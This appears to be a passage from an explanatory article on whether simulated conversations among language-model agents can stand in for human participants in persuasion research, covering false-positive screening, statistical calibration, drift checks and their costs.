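Hullman and colleagues separate exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests them. They accept simulations for many exploratory tasks but don't consider resemblance to past human results enough to justify using simulations in confirmatory research. Anthis and colleagues largely agree about current models, but the two groups differ over how soon simulations could replace human participants and what would justify doing so.

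Even exploratory use of a simulation can fail if it produces too many false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a researcher uses a simulation with those rates to screen 100 messages, of which 20 work. About 16 of the 20 effective messages would pass, along with 66 of the 80 ineffective ones. Only about a fifth of the messages that passed would work, the same share as before the screening. This is a worst case, since both percentages are upper limits and may come from different models, but it shows why a high replication rate is not enough to make a simulation useful for screening.

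For confirmation, Hullman and colleagues favor statistical calibration, which combines many simulated responses with a smaller human sample. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the simulated effect from the real effect in the human sample, then adds the difference to the estimate from the full simulation. If the full simulation estimates a campaign's effect at 0.2, and in the human sample the simulated effect is 0.25 and the real effect is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.2 + (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.55.

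This method can remove the average error that drift causes, but it doesn't make the agents informative. If their answers bear little relation to those of the people they represent, the simulated data add almost no precision to estimates from the human sample. Calibration also usually treats responses as independent, whereas agents in a conversation influence one another. To calibrate a simulated discussion, a researcher would probably need matching human groups and would have to count each group, rather than each person, as one observation.

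For contrarian beliefs, the evidence so far favors caution about simulated conversations. They can help a researcher choose which debunking messages to test, but they can't replace testing them on people.

### Checks and the errors they catch

The experiments on drift support five checks. Each catches an error that the others can miss.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| No-discussion control | Attributing the model's own movement to the other agents |
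| Both wordings of the claim | Mistaking a lean for or against any statement for a change of belief |
| Seeded beliefs on both sides | Mistaking a return to the model default for persuasion |
| Several models | Treating one model's habits as a general result |
| Human data for the same task | Accepting a result that the models share but people do not |

A no-discussion control is most useful when the researcher runs it both with and without the campaign. The invented example might then look like this, with every group starting at −2:

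| | No campaign | Campaign | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| Discussion | +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.2 |

Of the 3.0 points that the campaign first seemed to produce, 2.5 come from agents answering repeatedly on their own. Discussion without the campaign adds 0.3. The campaign itself adds 0.1 among agents who never talk and 0.2 among those who do. The researcher needs the no-discussion groups to tell whether conversation strengthened the campaign's effect or made no difference to it.

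Using both wordings matters for newer models too, as Pohl and colleagues found with universal basic income. Gemini 3 Flash agents that saw the statement that everyone should receive it lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments. Those that saw the opposite statement lowered it by only 0.05. People's support changed by similar amounts with either wording, 0.43 and 0.36. A researcher who used only one wording could have concluded that the comments were highly persuasive or that they had almost no effect, depending on the wording.

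To seed beliefs on both sides, the researcher repeats the simulation with agents that start at +2. If they fall to around +0.8 without the campaign, as far as the deniers rose, then the arguments for climate science are unlikely to explain the deniers' movement, and both groups are probably approaching the model's default. Testing a message for the opposite side also helps, because if only one side can persuade anyone, the simulation may be measuring the model's leanings.

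Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model they used, as they would report the demographics of a human sample, and ideally use more than one. The exact version and date also matter, because developers can change a model. Agreement between several models is reassuring but not conclusive, since they may have learned the same leanings from similar text.

Running all the simulated checks together takes 48 conditions (with and without the campaign, with and without discussion, two wordings, two starting sides and three models), or 240 runs if each condition is run five times. Larooij and Törnberg's example of a simple simulation, with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls, would cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, so 240 such runs would cost about $1,200. Simulations in which agents reread long conversations would cost much more.

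Human data are harder to get, and a small sample may be inconclusive. Shao and colleagues calculate that showing a simulated effect is within 0.1 standard deviations of the human one requires more than about 540 people in each of two groups, while a margin of 0.2 requires more than about 136 per group. These minimums assume that participants respond independently. The researcher should also check whether a prediction of no effect would pass the same test. If it would, a better test would use an outcome that the message clearly changed in people, such as the climate experiment's measure of their beliefs about what other Americans think.
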